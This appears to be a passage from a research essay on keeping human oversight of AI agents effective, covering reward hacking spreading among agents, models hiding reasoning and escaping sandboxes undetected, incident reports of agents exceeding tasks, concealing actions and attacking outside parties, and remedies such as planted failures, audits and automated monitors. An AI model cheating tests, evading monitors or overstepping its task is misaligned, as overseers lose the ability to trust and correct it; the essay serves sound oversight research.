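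An agent's good record may also stop being a useful guide to its behaviour when its circumstances change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A user who had checked fifty tasks by an agent working alone would have learned little about how it behaves in a team where others cheat.

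Commercial bias has received less attention. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on Gray Swan's test for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, and 17.0% on its test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Manipulation could serve a commercial purpose, but neither test measures whether a travel-booking agent favours hotels that pay its developer.

### When less checking is reasonable

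Models improve while users gain experience, and better models justify less monitoring. Someone who starts using an agent in September and checks it less in February may therefore be responding to a better product. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

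People may also have good reason to skip a check that rarely works. Suppose that reading a permission prompt costs 10p of someone's time and a dangerous command would do £100 of damage. If readers caught every dangerous command, reading the prompts would be worthwhile when more than 0.1% of commands were dangerous. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold would rise to about 0.7%. Users who bypass the prompts could therefore be right that they are not worth reading, even if the agent is no safer than they were told.

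Usage records cannot show whether a particular user is complacent, because they leave out how often the agent fails, how serious its failures are and how likely that user is to recognise one. They also cannot separate the effect of experience from differences between users. A company could learn more by following the same people while they use an unchanged model and planting a few harmless faults in their work.

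Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Software suits this approach because people can run it, test it and usually undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. It cautions that trust may develop differently in law, medicine or finance, where checking takes more effort. Waiting for signs of trouble also works poorly against commercial bias, because such bias often leaves no signs.

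### Agents that are harder to monitor

Many companies now use a second AI model to monitor an agent by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Such a monitor does not get bored, but the agent may still be able to evade it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

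凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes several of the tests. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. If an agent can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, its written reasoning gives a monitor less information. Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

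In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what an agent can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

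These results concern what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figures for how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored, which is the finding closest to the trust-based defector (TUD). A real agent would need to be able to tell when it is monitored and act accordingly to betray its user as TUD does.

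### Documented cases of exploited trust

Many records describe agents that disobeyed their users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by type. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, 6% reward hacking and 0.4% hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because we don't know how many tasks went well.

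*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more selective catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The catalogue scores these two features, but they don't show whether the agent had earned anyone's trust, since an agent can overreach and deceive on its first day.

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. In July, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scoring system, and agents in the test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, far outside their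 task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that these agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents exceeded their instructions before AISI had come to trust them. AISI responded by restricting internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

The closest match to the trust-based defector is a human developer. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a free package that let AI assistants send email. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Inspecting an early version did not protect people who then accepted updates automatically. It is unclear whether the developer made any money from the emails.

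In an older case, an operator profited from commercial bias. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, which made medical records software, had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for designing alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The alerts followed simple rules and were not an AI agent, but the doctors, like a traveller whose agent earns commission, could see each recommendation without seeing who had paid for it.

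Such cases are few, and in both of these a person planned the exploitation. There appears to be no well-documented case of a deployed AI agent that, on its own initiative, behaved well until its user stopped checking and then cheated for gain. That may be because such betrayal is rare, or because agents have only recently become capable of it. But complaints and catalogues contain only what someone noticed, and a user who had stopped checking might not notice a betrayal.

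## Tests of ways to keep people monitoring

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work benefits from checking only if the checks find enough to repay the effort. Let p be the share of items that contain a failure, s the chance that a check finds it, B the reviewer's gain from finding it and ε the cost of the check. Checking is then worthwhile when

p · s · B > ε.

In the earlier example of padded invoices, a check costs £5 and finding a padded invoice gains £100, so checking is worthwhile only if p, the chance that a check finds one, is above 5%. The remedies tested so far change different parts of this condition.

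| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Raise p without real harm | Keep it rewarded |
| Training with failures | Raises s, and the reviewer's own estimate of p | Makes it seem more rewarding |
| Random audits | Make cheating unprofitable | Make constant checking unnecessary |
| Committing to an answer first | Reduces the extra effort of disagreeing with the AI | Makes it cheaper, after more initial work |
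| Better evidence | Lowers ε | Makes it cheaper |
| Automated monitors | Hand the check to a machine | Make routine checking unnecessary, but someone must monitor the monitor |

Making checks cheaper helps only until failures become too rare. If a check costs £1 instead of £5, it is worthwhile down to a failure rate of 1%, but below that the reviewer does better by not checking. Planted failures can keep checking worthwhile even when real failures have disappeared.

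### Planted failures

Many airports plant fake threats in screeners' ordinary work. Their systems add images of guns, bombs and knives to the X-ray scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). When a screener raises the alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who miss too many projections.

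These images have the same effect as the persistent defectors in the evolutionary models, who give TFT players an advantage over ALLC players. A screener who stops looking will soon score worse than one who keeps looking, even if no passenger brings a bomb for years. But a planted failure does no damage, so a reviewer who misses one loses nothing unless the employer attaches a consequence. If only 1% of invoices are padded, an employer could plant fakes in another 4% and pay £100 for each fake found. The reviewer would then break even on checking, but the employer would spend an average of up to £4 per invoice on rewards. Penalties for missed fakes create the same incentive for less money.

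Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers to 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. They took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

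The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. Planting fake overcharges might therefore teach a reviewer to find overcharges but not hotel bookings skewed by commission.

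Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. They also list methods that had failed to prevent the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback showing which parts of the display a person had not yet viewed.

Airport screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests. The average detection rate in the covert tests was 79%. The study does not show how much the planted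 images improved detection, because it had no comparison group working without them.

The scores became less informative over time. At first, about 93 planted images per screener were enough to tell better screeners from worse ones with moderate reliability. Four years later it took 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all the planted images. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

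Some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* About a third contained visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who only ever sees projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no projection, so airports still need covert tests with real objects.

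Realistic tests are hard to make in AI work too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. AI reviewers found the first set of errors too easily, and the benchmark became harder only when its creators also deleted important information from the papers.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI companies' internal agents and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have already tested some of the monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

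*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends including clean cases in such a test, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test also needs many cases to judge one person. Suppose a reviewer finds half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. By the paper's formula, a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases would only narrow that reviewer's true detection rate to between about 31% and 69%, assuming the same rate of false alarms.

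Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that when people miss planted errors, the response could be a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that people may start working towards the score instead of the purpose behind it.

### Training that exposes people to failures

Companies have tested planted failures combined with training on a large scale by sending employees fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks usually sees a training page. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible.

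*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that phishing training helped, but employees rarely read the material, and the study attributed the benefit to the regular reminder that phishing exists. This agrees with the visual-search experiments, in which planted targets helped by making targets seem more common. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for training content. In a trial with 355 university students and staff, mindfulness exercises reduced susceptibility to phishing, while additional rules had less effect.

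Experiencing an automated system's failures can make people monitor it more carefully than a warning does, though the effect may be narrow. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 people operated a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

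Training about AI has a mixed record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. The training may have reduced the damage, but it did not prevent it. Teaching people a model's typical errors is also difficult. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) suggests this is partly because people struggle to tell whether a particular question matches the description of a failure.

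In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone than the general public to follow flawed AI advice, which offers some hope. The cadets had training in decision-making, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### Random audits

Audits can deter a cheat without anyone checking every item. In the inspection game, cheating stops being profitable once the inspection rate exceeds g/F, the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. If auditors recognise only a share s of the cheating they examine, the audit rate a has to be higher:

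a > g / (sF).

If an agent's developer earns £20 commission on each unsuitable booking and would pay £1,000 for each one detected, auditing just over 2% of bookings is enough to make unsuitable bookings unprofitable, provided auditors recognise every one they check. The table shows how the required rate rises when auditors miss some. The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

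| Penalty compared with gain | Auditors recognise all cheating | Auditors recognise half | Auditors recognise 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 40% | No rate is enough |
| 25 times | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| 50 times | 2% | 4% | 15% |

The best field evidence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a study of more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken measured missing spending as the gap between their estimates and the villages' accounts. Announcing that the government would audit every project, instead of 4%, reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, and the savings more than paid for the audits. Inviting more villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average.

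At an audit rate of 4%, even perfect auditors deter cheating only if the penalty exceeds 25 times the gain. When an audit is certain, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Olken compared only rates of 4% and 100%, so the experiment does not show whether auditing 20% or 30% of projects would have worked nearly as well.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors will keep auditing. Once cheating becomes rare, auditors find little and someone will be tempted to cut the audits, as in the inspection game. An organisation therefore has to fix the audit rate in advance and judge the audits by more than the number of cheats they catch.

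Audits can only find cheating, not deter it, if an agent's tendency to cheat came from training and does not respond to penalties. Finding it takes time. At the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, perfect audits of 5% of an agent's tasks would have a 64% chance of finding at least one case over 500 tasks for Claude Fable 5.2, and an 18% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Making people think before they accept

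A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree. Designers can ask reviewers for their own answer before showing the AI's, or require some other mental work before approval. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence. In tasks with a single decision, forcing functions reduced excessive reliance on AI more dependably than explanations did. However, three forcing functions failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

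*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a university course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. By design, four of the eight were flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to explain their decision in writing.

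| | Decision only | Decision with written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students who gave reasons became more selective without becoming more suspicious of good advice. They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. Half the suggestions in the trial were flawed, a far higher share than a good AI agent would normally give. The trial covered only one class activity, so it does not show whether people would still write thoughtful reasons after hundreds of sound suggestions.

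Medical trials have not settled whether the person or the AI should give an opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

Forcing functions take time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. They could also make people reject too much AI output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that efforts to prevent excessive trust may lead people to discount good output. Where the AI is nearly always right, this could cause more errors than it prevents.

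### Making output cheaper to verify

People check and correct AI output more when doing so is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when each correction took extra effort.

Explanations often fail to reduce the effort of checking an AI's answer. AI Watchdog's summary includes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem unaided.

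Evidence can also persuade people who do not examine it closely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But supporting citations made them more likely to accept the model's answer even when it was wrong. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one.

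By these figures, citations improve the final answers only if the model is right in more than about 57% of such disagreements, so they make the answers worse when the model is often wrong or deliberately misleading. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because they already agreed with the answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

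People may also choose the wrong check. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect, because they had run generic checks that could not expose it or had misread evidence that did. An easier check would have helped them only if it tested for the right fault.

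### Automated monitors

An automated monitor can read far more of an agent's work than people can. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged records and at most about one in a million of all records, so people at Anthropic depend on the monitors to select what they read.

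People must also be able to act on a monitor's warnings. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, but the agents' run continued for another two and a half hours. If a serious incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at 50 a week would take almost two years.

A second monitor adds less if it misses the same things as the first. Two monitors that each miss 11% of dangerous commands would together miss about 1.2% if their errors were independent, but still 11% if they had identical blind spots. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found surprisingly little correlation between the errors that different language models caught, a good reason to use monitors from different developers. But the errors planted in that study were not the work of an agent trying to avoid detection. Pistillo and colleagues also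 warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

People can also miss what an automated monitor misses. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer let through, well below their overall refusal rate. This is weak evidence that the commands an automated reviewer misses are also harder for people to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem to grow in AI-generated research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones people overlook.

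A better monitor can also leave people less able to take over from it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that chooses how much to spend on keeping its reviewers skilled. Human skill is less useful while a good monitor is working, so the organisation cuts back on practice even if it bears all the losses from undetected errors.

| Monitor | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
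|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These results come from a simulation, and the better monitor still lowers the organisation's total expected cost. The danger comes from failures that coincide with an interruption, and an exploitative agent might be able to arrange such an interruption or wait for one.

Some regulators require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan cite US rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reviewers of AI work could similarly have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular tests on planted errors.

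Retraining people only after the monitor fails leaves a gap before the training takes effect. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect, they must start with about 37% more skill than the job requires to remain good enough until the training works.
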